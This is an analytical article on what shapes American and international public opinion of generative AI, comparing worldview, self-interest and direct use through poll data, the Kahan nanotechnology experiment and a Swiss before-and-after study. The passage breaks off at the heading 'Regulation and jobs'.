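# Public attitudes toward generative AI: the roles of worldview and direct experience

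## Attitudes, worldviews and experience: the terms and the rival explanations

Public attitudes toward generative AI are ordinary people's favorable and unfavorable judgments of systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images, sound or code on request. Pollsters, political scientists and psychologists study these attitudes, mostly through surveys and mostly in the United States. Many of their questions are about artificial intelligence in general, a much wider category that also includes face recognition and self-driving cars.

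A common claim in this research is that opposition to AI tracks a person's worldview more than their experience with the technology. Worldview here means the general political, cultural and moral outlook a person held before forming any view on AI. If experience shapes opinion, attitudes should shift as more people use chatbots at work and at home. If worldview matters more, a person could use a chatbot for years and still object to it, and would change their mind only for some other reason, such as a party leader taking a side. But "opposition", "experience" and "tracks" can each mean several things, and the evidence looks quite different depending on which meaning a researcher chooses.

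### Using it, trusting it, liking it, wanting rules for it

A bookkeeper can use a chatbot every morning to draft emails and check spreadsheet formulas and still want the government to restrict such systems, without contradiction. Use is behavior, and it may have more to do with a deadline or a boss than with enthusiasm. Trust is a belief about the output, and the bookkeeper may trust the chatbot with an email but not with a tax rule. Attitude, in the sense that matters most here, is the overall judgment for or against AI. Support for regulation is a view about what government should do, so it depends partly on what the bookkeeper thinks of government. The same person would therefore appear to favor AI in a survey about use alone and to oppose it in a survey about regulation alone.

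According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), research on attitudes toward AI began with single questions about approval and has moved toward sets of questions that distinguish worries about biased algorithms, lack of transparency, misinformation and the displacement of human decisions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses an American survey called AIMS, measures perceived risk, trust and support for regulation separately, and divides trust into three types.

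Support for regulation is probably the easiest of these to misread. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of opinion on the European Union's rules for AI in general, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people judged existing EU regulation adequate, and that ideology had little direct effect. Someone can like AI and still want more regulation because they think the current rules are inadequate, so their answer should not be counted as opposition to AI.

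### What counts as experience

Direct experience means a person's own contact with AI, which can take different forms. The bookkeeper chooses the task, sees the result and can close the window. A job applicant whose résumé a screening program rejects also has experience of AI, but didn't choose it and may never learn how the decision was made. A translator whose clients now pay only for corrections to machine drafts has been affected by AI too, perhaps without using a chatbot. These kinds of contact could easily push opinion in opposite directions. A question about how often people use chatbots doesn't measure the applicant's or the translator's experience, so a weak link between use and opinion wouldn't show that experience is unimportant.

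Familiarity is different again. It means how much a person has heard or knows about AI, with or without using it.

Experience and worldview can also be hard to separate. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States on how AI should be moderated, lists personal experience and political ideology as separate influences. It then describes party and gender as "group-level involvement", another way in which people experience AI. The reasoning is that Republican leaders have attacked content moderation as biased and as a threat to free speech, so Republican supporters approach the subject as members of a group with a grievance. People may well experience politics this way, but a comparison of worldview with experience has to count party as part of worldview, because otherwise the two categories overlap.

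### Four explanations of where opinions come from

The experience explanation is the simplest. People try a chatbot and judge generative AI by how useful they find it. If so, their opinions should improve or worsen after they start using it, depending on how well it works for them, and a Democrat and a Republican with similar experiences should end up with similar opinions.

According to the self-interest explanation, people oppose AI if they stand to lose from it and support it if they stand to gain, whether or not they have any direct experience of it. Opposition should therefore be concentrated among groups such as illustrators, call-center workers and the neighbors of planned data centers. Sears, Hensler and Speer (1979), in *Whites' Opposition to "Busing"*, defined self-interest narrowly, counting an attitude as self-interested if it favors policies that bring the most benefit and the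 least cost to "the individual's private material well-being". Later researchers have had to address this definition.

They contrasted it with symbolic politics, the theory that adults bring their opinions into line with loyalties and values they absorbed before adulthood. They used busing as a test case, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighborhood to integrate the schools racially. In a 1972 American election survey, having children whom the policy might affect made no significant difference to white respondents' opposition, while racial intolerance and political conservatism had strong effects.

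Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, widened the test to four issues: unemployment, national health insurance, busing, and law and order. Short-term self-interest had "very little effect" on people's policy preferences or votes, while ideology, party identification and racial prejudice had major effects. Sears and colleagues also tested whether self-interest mattered more under certain conditions, such as when people saw the issue as a major national problem, were highly sophisticated about politics or thought the government was responsive, and found no difference. Lau and Heldman (2009), in *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy*, repeated the analysis for health insurance and guaranteed jobs, using American election surveys from 1972 to 2004, and got the same basic result. They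 did find some evidence that a person's social and information environment changes how much self-interest matters.

An obvious objection is that the finding depends heavily on how self-interest is defined. A white parent with no child in the school system might oppose busing because it threatens the position of the neighborhood or of white people as a group. That is a kind of interest, but the narrow measure doesn't count it. Sears and colleagues conceded that they could not definitively rule out that group membership, or the symbolic attitudes themselves, reflected long-term self-interest. The same problem arises with AI. A salaried illustrator who objects on behalf of freelancers has no private material stake, yet it would be odd to attribute the objection to party loyalty.

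A later study, *Hands Off My Obamacare* (Reny and Sears, 2020), helps explain the bookkeeper's case. It examined the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform that required people to buy insurance or pay a fine. Symbolic attitudes again far outweighed self-interest in opinions about health policy, but in polling data on more than a million people, both influenced decisions to buy insurance. Buying insurance, unlike holding an opinion, costs money. If the pattern carries over, people's use of chatbots could depend on their interests while their attitude to chatbots depends on their loyalties, and neither would reliably predict the other.

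Symbolic politics has difficulty explaining attitudes toward anything new. People over thirty could not have formed loyalties about chatbots as children. Something has to connect the new object to an old loyalty, perhaps a party cue (a signal political leaders use to show supporters which side is theirs) or a resemblance to something people already have feelings about, such as large corporations. Until that happens, the theory gives no strong reason to expect a division.

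Cultural cognition, the last of the four, holds that values affect opinion by shaping what people take the facts to be, whereas in symbolic politics a loyalty can settle the matter without any view of the facts. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a paper from the legal scholar Dan Kahan's research group, describes cultural values as "cognitively prior to facts in public risk conflicts". Kahan (2010) argues in *Fixing the Communications Failures* that people are emotionally inclined to dismiss a claim their own group rejects because accepting it could divide them from their peers.

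This theory makes a prediction that the experience explanation does not. Give people with different values the same balanced information, and they may move apart. (None of the four quite covers an opponent who holds the view as a plain matter of right and wrong.)

### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan's group tested that prediction on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. At the end of 2006, about four in five Americans had heard little or nothing about it. The minority who had heard more tended to like it, and some observers concluded that support would grow as awareness spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the journal article on the experiment, calls this the "familiarity hypothesis".

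In the fuller working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the polls might equally be explained by people who already like new technology choosing to read about it. To distinguish between these explanations, they questioned about 1,850 Americans online in December 2006. Roughly 1,500 read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other listed possible harms, which were particles that might injure people who breathe them in, damage to the environment, and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits)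 to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

Kahan and colleagues also measured each person's values on two scales adapted from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. One runs from hierarchy, a preference for distributing goods and duties along fixed lines such as gender, race and class, to egalitarianism, which rejects such lines. The other runs from individualism, in which people secure their own well-being without collective interference, to communitarianism, in which the group looks after its members and its interests come first. The researchers expected hierarchs and individualists to play down the risks of a new technology, since acknowledging them would justify restricting markets and challenging elites. They expected egalitarians and communitarians, who tend to be suspicious of industry, to take the risks seriously.

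| Group | Average with definition only | Average with balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

On average the information had no effect, but people with opposed values moved in opposite directions. Among those who had read only the definition, hierarchical individualists were 0.08 of a point less favorable to nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians. Among those who had read the two paragraphs, they were 0.24 of a point more favorable. The paragraphs did not mention politics or values.

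The evidence also went against the familiarity hypothesis. People who had heard little about nanotechnology before the survey were no more favorable after reading about it. Those who had heard a fair amount were less worried about nearly everything on the researchers' list, including mad cow disease, private gun ownership, nuclear power and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology can't plausibly have made anyone less worried about mad cow disease. Kahan and colleagues concluded that prior dispositions such as individualism lead people both to learn about the technology and to like it.

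The journal article calls this "strong evidence", which seems a little generous. A swing of about a third of a point on a four-point scale is real but modest, and only about 350 informed readers were split among the four combined value types, an average of fewer than ninety each. The divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians passed only a lenient statistical test, though the one between individualists and communitarians did better. Republicans and Democrats also drew apart, but not by a statistically significant amount. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier paper on the same data, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues took the party result (p = .11) to mean an 89 percent likelihood that the effect was real. That misreads the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no effect.

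A bigger limitation in applying the result to generative AI is that the subjects read two paragraphs about nanotechnology rather than using a nanotechnology product for months. The experiment is evidence about the effect of information, and using a tool may affect people differently.

### What "tracks" can mean

In its weakest sense, "opposition tracks worldview" describes a correlation in which people with one outlook oppose AI more often than people with another. The nanotechnology data show a similar correlation for familiarity. Among people who had read only the definition, 81 percent of those already familiar with the technology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Sample quality matters a great deal for claims like this. A probability sample, which researchers draw at random from the whole population, gives good grounds for thinking that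 the gap exists in the country at large and not just among people who like taking surveys, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists.

A stronger sense is prediction with other traits held constant. Researchers use regression, a statistical technique, to check whether outlook still goes with opinion among people who are alike in age, education, party and so on. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* describes this as the dominant approach in research on AI attitudes, but warns that it estimates average effects, so it can miss subgroups that think in quite different ways. The nanotechnology table shows how much a flat overall average can hide.

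A predictor that survives such controls isn't necessarily a cause, though people often treat it as one. In the nanotechnology study, Kahan and colleagues ran a regression on the people who had read only the definition. They held constant gender, race, age, income, education, party, ideology, both value scales, trust in government and worry about nuclear power and global warming. Prior knowledge of nanotechnology was by far the strongest predictor of a favorable view, and the value scales had little predictive power. That result alone would suggest that familiarity matters more than worldview. But when the same team gave information to people who lacked it, those people became no more favorable on average. The information was only two paragraphs long, so this doesn't prove that deep knowledge has no effect. It does show the limits of a regression, which can hold constant only what the questionnaire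 measured.

Adding a question about feelings raised the share of the variation in opinion that the regression accounted for from 18 to 29 percent, and feelings became the strongest predictor. But a good feeling about nanotechnology is very close to being a favorable opinion of it, so these results overstate how much feelings explain.

The strongest sense of "tracks" is causal, meaning that a change in a person's experience or worldview changes their opinion. A single survey can't establish this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* includes this limitation of its own data, along with the risk that taking all the measures from one questionnaire can bias the links between them. Panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, provide better evidence because they show the order of events. If a person's opinion of AI improved only after their first month with a chatbot,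 that is some evidence that experience changed it, though people who take up a chatbot may have been warming to AI already. People interviewed repeatedly might also shift their answers just to seem open-minded, which is why Kahan and colleagues avoided questioning the same subjects before and after they read the information.

Random assignment deals with most of this. If chance decides who receives a treatment, the treated and untreated groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. This works better for testing experience than for testing worldview, because researchers can give a chatbot to one group and withhold it from another, but they cannot assign people a conservative upbringing. In the nanotechnology experiment, the researchers controlled who read the paragraphs but not who was an individualist, so something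 correlated with individualism could have caused the filtering. To test worldview through random assignment, researchers have to use a stand-in, such as a message from a party leader.

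## What people say about AI, and how it has changed

American worry about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared and has stayed high since. The longest run of comparable figures comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization that selects its respondents at random. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in November 2021, 38 percent in December 2022, and 52 percent by the summer of 2023. The next two figures were 51 and 50 percent, and in June 2026 the share was 52 percent again. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the last four figures are nearly indistinguishable. The share who were more excited than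 concerned fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 9 percent in 2026.

Pew's December 2022 survey took place only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Concern then jumped, while the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points and the excited share fell by five. It looks as though many people with mixed feelings became mainly concerned.

Pew changed its wording early in the series. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. The change probably didn't ruin the comparison, because concern moved by a single point when Pew dropped the definition, and the jump came one survey later. It is harder to account for changes in what people picture when they hear "AI". Someone who thought of a voice assistant in 2021 may well have thought of a chatbot in 2026, and the figures can't show whether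 people changed their opinion of the same technology or were judging a different one.

Each year, Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the "more harm" share fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, when 3,270 adults answered. Pew's series has no such dip. The questions may explain the difference, since a person can be as uneasy as ever about the spread of AI and still think it hasn't done much harm so far. Both pollsters found that opinion in 2026 was about where it had been in 2023.

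### What a middle answer does

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent American surveys that used probability samples and asked about AI in general. The surveys come from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University (by telephone), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos (for ABC News and the Washington Post).

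| Survey (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Positive % | Middle % | Negative % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9 | 37 | 52 |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Harm or good | 9 | 52 | 39 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | Impact on the U.S. over ten years | 18 | 35 | 39 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Harm or good | 34 | none | 55 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 42 | none | 57 |

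Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the margin depends heavily on which answers each survey offered. In Pew's figures, there are nearly six worried people for each excited one. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos figures, the ratio of negative to positive answers is about four to three.

The fairest comparison is probably between Gallup and Quinnipiac, which asked similar questions about harm and good two months apart. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and its negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's and its positive share 25 points higher. The polls also differed in other ways, including that one was by telephone and the other online. But if the middle answer explains most of the difference in results, people who choose "equal amounts" lean slightly favorable when they have to pick a side. The 9 percent that both Pew and Gallup report would then greatly understate how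 many Americans see more good than bad in AI. Roser is right about the direction of opinion, but the ratio of more than five to one that he quotes from Pew is much less reliable.

Strong opinions about AI's effect on society skew more negative than opinions overall. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent of respondents called AI bad for society, including 17 percent who called it "extremely" bad, while only 2 percent called it extremely good. Respondents split almost evenly on AI's effect on them personally, with 50 percent calling it good and 49 percent calling it bad.

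Wording also affects answers about the gravest risks. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of people were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. In an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll a month later, only 33 percent said there was a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. These answers are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely, but headlines based on each poll would give very different impressions.

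### From medical research to privacy

An overall opinion of AI also averages people's views of very different uses. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans said how they expect AI to affect 13 areas over the next ten years. The net score is the percentage expecting a positive impact minus the percentage expecting a negative one.

| Area | Asked in 2026 | Positive % | Negative % | Net |
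|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | Feb.–Mar. | 57 | 16 | +41 |
| Effectiveness of government services | Feb.–Mar. | 24 | 31 | −7 |
| Education and skills | June–July | 29 | 40 | −11 |
| The economy | Feb.–Mar. | 19 | 38 | −19 |
| The creative arts | Feb.–Mar. | 22 | 43 | −21 |
| Household utility costs | Feb.–Mar. | 14 | 38 | −24 |
| Mental health and well-being | Feb.–Mar. | 17 | 48 | −31 |
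| Environmental protection | June–July | 15 | 48 | −33 |
| U.S. competition with China | Feb.–Mar. | 5 | 43 | −38 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | June–July | 12 | 51 | −39 |
| Employment and jobs | June–July | 12 | 58 | −46 |
| Children's safety online | June–July | 11 | 61 | −50 |
| Personal privacy and data security | June–July | 6 | 69 | −63 |

The questions ran in two separate surveys, so this isn't strictly a single ranking. That probably matters little at the top and bottom. Between the two surveys, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which is within sampling error. But opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose by 12 points in those four months, and utility costs might have scored worse in the summer for the same reason. The China item is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what a positive impact on competition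 would be, and 30 percent were unsure.

Medical research is the only area with a positive score, more than a hundred points above privacy. Education, the arts and online information, where people are most likely to encounter generative AI, all have negative scores. Very few respondents do medical research themselves, and they like the idea of AI finding new treatments without having seen it happen. At least some favorable opinion, like some unfavorable opinion, must therefore come from something other than use.

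### Adults under thirty

The national figure has been flat since 2023, but it combines two large shifts in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) uses Pew's series to break down by age the percentage of people who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
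| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults were the least concerned group in every survey up to 2025, but they are now within four points of the oldest group.

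Survey subgroups are small, so their figures vary from one poll to the next, but other pollsters have found the same shift. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. ABC News reported that 65 percent of under-30s called AI bad for society in October 2026, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over.

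The people in the "adults under 30" group also change from year to year. Many of those in the 2026 group were still at school in 2021, so the five-year rise could in principle come from new members with more negative views. But only about a twelfth of the group is replaced each year, so most of Gallup's 11-point rise in a single year must have come from people already in the group changing their views.

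Expectations of job losses don't by themselves explain why concern about AI has changed differently across age groups. According to McClain and Park, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. But the share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, from 69 to 72 percent, while their general concern about AI fell. The same forecast may alarm young people more because they have more of their working lives ahead of them.

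Younger people are not always more opposed to AI. eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* covered a survey in which more teenagers expected AI to be good for society (31 percent) than bad (26 percent). Outside the United States, older people were still more worried than younger people in 2025. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that this was true in every country in Pew's survey that year. The gap was widest in Greece, where 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. Job fears may follow a different pattern from general concern. The Next Web (2026) reported a European Commission survey of 18 member states that spring in which younger, poorer and less educated people were the most afraid of AI displacing jobs.

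### More use, no better opinion

Opinion of AI has not improved as use has spread, although the experience explanation predicts that it would if most people find chatbots useful. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports, from a repeated survey, that half of American adults had used at least one major AI tool in November 2024 and 72 percent had by the summer of 2026. Over the same period, the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46 percent overall, but it rose sharply in one party and fell sharply in the other. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 percent, while the view that AI does more harm than good became more common.

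The Rutgers figures need some caution because they come from volunteers in an online panel, whom the researchers matched to the population by quotas and weighting. The first survey had 4,767 respondents and the latest had 5,154. Roser left all such polls out of his comparison. He cites an opt-in poll in which a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent in Pew's random sample. A trend is more reliable than a level if the method stays the same, since a constant bias cancels out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, using a random sample, found that 79 percent had used or interacted with AI in the past month in June–July 2026, so wide use is not limited to online volunteers. That was down from 84 percent in the spring, even though mostly the same people took both surveys. Growth in use may therefore be less steady than the Rutgers figures suggest.

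The puzzle has several possible explanations, and national totals can't show which is right. Using a chatbot may leave people's general opinion of AI unchanged. Or it may improve their opinion while news about jobs, data centers and cheating worsens everyone's, so the two effects cancel out. Newer users may also differ from the early enthusiasts. In the Rutgers survey, 31 percent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, and reluctant users raise the usage figures without making public opinion more favorable. Among daily users, 48 percent were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

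The large rise in concern that Pew measured was over by August 2023. More than a year later, only half of Americans in the Rutgers survey had used a major AI tool, so much of the rise must have occurred among people who had heard about ChatGPT but not yet tried it. Concern has barely changed in the years when use spread fastest. This makes it harder to argue that use is the main driver of national opinion, in either direction, but it doesn't show much about how use affects an individual's views.

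### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two Swiss surveys, one from before the release of ChatGPT and one from after. The first had 1,514 respondents in January and February 2022, and the second had a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both groups rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job candidates to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing a prisoner.

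Averaged over the seven decisions, "not acceptable at all" rose from about 24 to 30 percent of answers, and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13 to 10 percent. The share saying that only a human should decide, without AI, rose from 18 to 26 percent. Average acceptance fell significantly for most of the decisions (the paper gives the number as four in one place and five in another). People were most hostile to AI in decisions about releasing prisoners, ending therapy and hiring, so in Switzerland too, acceptance depends heavily on the application. Left-right political orientation did not predict average acceptance in either year.

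None of the seven decisions involves using a chatbot to write an email or essay. Before asking the questions, Baumann and colleagues defined AI with examples that included voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition. If ChatGPT reduced acceptance, it did so by changing how people felt about other kinds of AI.

The two surveys cannot establish that ChatGPT's release lowered acceptance of AI. They interviewed different people, and although quotas and weighting made the samples alike in age, gender, language, education and politics, they could still differ in something nobody measured, such as interest in technology. A bigger problem, which even perfectly matched samples would not solve, is that ChatGPT reached the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of Swiss people who lived through the same 17 months without it. Over the same period, AI's share of Swiss news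 coverage roughly tripled and members of parliament raised the subject far more often, and either change could also have lowered acceptance.

The averages also can't show who changed. By the second survey, 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT or used it regularly. Suppose "not acceptable at all" had fallen from 24 to 20 percent among these users and risen from 24 to 38 percent among everyone else. The overall figure would still have been 30 percent, even though users had become more accepting of AI. Baumann and colleagues can't test this, because respondents in 2022 couldn't say whether they would later use ChatGPT. They write only that the boom "is associated with" lower acceptance.

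Acceptance held fairly steady among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education. It fell significantly for five decisions among women, but only for loans among men. Graduates and men probably also used ChatGPT more, in which case the fall was concentrated among people with less experience of it. That would suggest that the fall was due more to news coverage and general unease than to disappointing encounters with the chatbot.

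### Rich countries and poor ones

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards, though concern is common elsewhere too. In September 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented Pew's survey of 37 countries. Across those countries, a median of 37 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41 percent were equally concerned and excited, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The 2025 medians were 34 and 42 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, but that survey covered only 25 countries, so the three-point difference in concern isn't evidence of a trend.

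Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published a survey, also of 37 countries, with much more positive results. In 34 of them, people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative feelings (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, does note high levels of worry in Western countries. The two surveys may have covered different countries, but the questions probably explain more of the difference. Anyone who sees a serious risk could naturally answer "concerned", even if they feel positive about AI overall.

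National income is the most popular explanation for the differences between countries. The Economics Observatory cites an Ipsos poll in which every country with income per head below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway were among the most cautious. Another international poll, covered by GZERO Media (2026), also found the most pessimism in advanced economies, above all in the United States and Canada. This tendency is well supported but has large exceptions. Singapore is rich and optimistic, and Pew's 2026 survey found more people in Israel mainly excited than mainly concerned. Brazil is much poorer than any of the cautious countries in the Ipsos poll, yet about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned in 2025.

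Income can't affect opinion directly, so researchers have suggested what might explain the link. One suggestion is that people in richer countries know more about digital technology and therefore more about its dangers. Pew Research Center (2025) supports the first part of this explanation, finding that people in richer countries had generally heard or read more about AI. In Japan, 53 percent had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 12 percent in Kenya. Within countries, however, greater awareness seems to go with less concern. Young adults, the more educated and people who are constantly online had heard the most about AI, while older people, the less educated and those who use the internet less were the most likely to be concerned. If hearing about AI made people worry, the educated and the constantly online should have been more worried.

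Awareness better explains expectations about jobs. According to TechSpot, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. So were wealthier and more educated people in many middle-income countries, largely because poorer and less educated people there were more often unsure. Part of the gap between rich and poor countries therefore reflects differences in how many people have an opinion at all. In the median country, a quarter of people didn't know what AI would do to jobs.

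Another proposal is that generative AI threatens the office and service work that rich countries depend on, while poorer countries see a chance to modernize and make up for missing skills. Nigeria fits this pattern, as the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs than to remove them, though only by 27 percent to 26. The pattern doesn't hold for South Korea, where 76 percent of people in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share in the survey. Yet a year earlier, Pew Research Center found that only 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share of any country, compared with about half of Australians.

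## Which opinions follow party and which follow personal use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and broke down every answer by party and by AI use. Heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country than people who never use it, but they were almost as opposed to a data center nearby. Democrats and Republicans differed little on AI's overall effect but a lot on regulation, jobs and data centers.

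The survey asked how often people had used or interacted with AI in the past month. In the table, non-users are the 253 people who answered "never", and heavy users are the 483 who answered "many times" or "almost every day". The party groups are 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans.

| Opinion | Non-users % | Heavy users % | Gap by use | Democrats % | Republicans % | Gap by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
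| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | 54 | 29 | 25 | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 63 | 8 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Opposes new data centers in own area | 64 | 60 | 4 | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| AI will harm employment and jobs | 58 | 57 | 1 | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| AI will harm education and skills | 49 | 31 | 18 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| AI will harm children's safety online | 66 | 55 | 11 | 66 | 57 | 9 |
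| AI will harm the accuracy of online news | 57 | 49 | 8 | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| AI will harm the environment | 54 | 46 | 8 | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| AI will harm privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | −1 | 74 | 65 | 9 |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample, but about 8 for non-users, 6 for heavy users and 5 or 6 for each party. Sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation only when the gap between heavy users and non-users is at least about 10 points, or the gap between parties is at least 7 or 8. The 5-point party gap on AI's overall impact and the 8-point use gap on regulation are both too small. Comparisons between gaps are even less certain. For data centers, the party gap exceeds the use gap by 11 points, which is within the margin of error of roughly 12.

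People plausibly follow their party on issues where the parties already have positions. Regulation and the environment divided Democrats and Republicans long before ChatGPT. Neither party has an equally familiar answer to whether AI will be good for the country, and on that question daily users can also draw on their own experience. Views on medical research fit this explanation. In the spring round of the survey, 72 percent of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users, while the share was 57 percent in both parties. Even so, the gap between heavy users and non-users looks more like general confidence in the technology than something people learned by using it.

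Other subjects fit this pattern less well. Opinions about children's safety and online news differ about as much by use as by party. The parties have many views about government services, but in the spring the share of people expecting AI to harm those services differed slightly more by use (40 percent against 24) than by party (37 against 26).

### How far to trust the comparison

Party and use are almost unrelated in this survey. About a third of each party are heavy users and about a fifth are non-users, so the party gaps and the use gaps do not explain each other. Age should shrink the gap in expected impact between users and non-users rather than create it, because people over 65 were the least negative about AI's impact but used it less than younger people. A third of them had not used AI in the past month, compared with about 15 percent of those under 50. The Annenberg Public Policy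 Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that the gap in expected impact remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. The other gaps in the table are not adjusted for these factors, and age or education could explain part of them.

The comparison also favors use over party in one respect. It compares the two ends of the use scale and omits the 583 light users in between, while the party groups include nearly everyone who identifies with a party, even weakly. Committed Democrats and committed Republicans would probably differ more.

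The 25-point gap may also be too high. In the spring, 46 percent of non-users and 34 percent of heavy users expected a negative impact, a gap of 12 points, and light users were no more positive than non-users. The difference between the two gaps is within sampling error, so the true gap could easily be between 12 and 25 points.

The answers also depend on what people count as using AI. The survey asked about AI of any kind, so someone who reads the automatic summary above their search results might answer "almost every day" or "never", depending on whether they think of it as AI. Only 16 percent chose "almost every day". Two months later, Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reported a poll by the progressive group Navigator Research in which a majority used AI at least once a day. Habits can't have changed that much over a summer. The table is therefore evidence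 about people who see themselves as AI users, but only weak evidence about users of generative AI.

The small party gap on AI's overall effect also depends on wording. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News and its partners, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points, compared with 5 in the Annenberg survey. About a third of each party chose a neutral option in the Annenberg survey that the ABC poll didn't offer, and Democrats in that group may lean negative and Republicans positive. The parties may also have moved apart between July and October.

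In the same poll, 57 percent of Republicans said AI was good for them personally, while 55 percent of Democrats said it was bad for them. If the two parties use AI about equally often, as the Annenberg figures suggest, the amount of use can't explain this difference. The parties were even further apart on the risk of greater economic inequality, which two-thirds of Democrats and just over a third of Republicans rated as high. People with different incomes gave similar answers, though if self-interest shaped these opinions, they would probably vary more by income than by party.

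### Regulation and jobs

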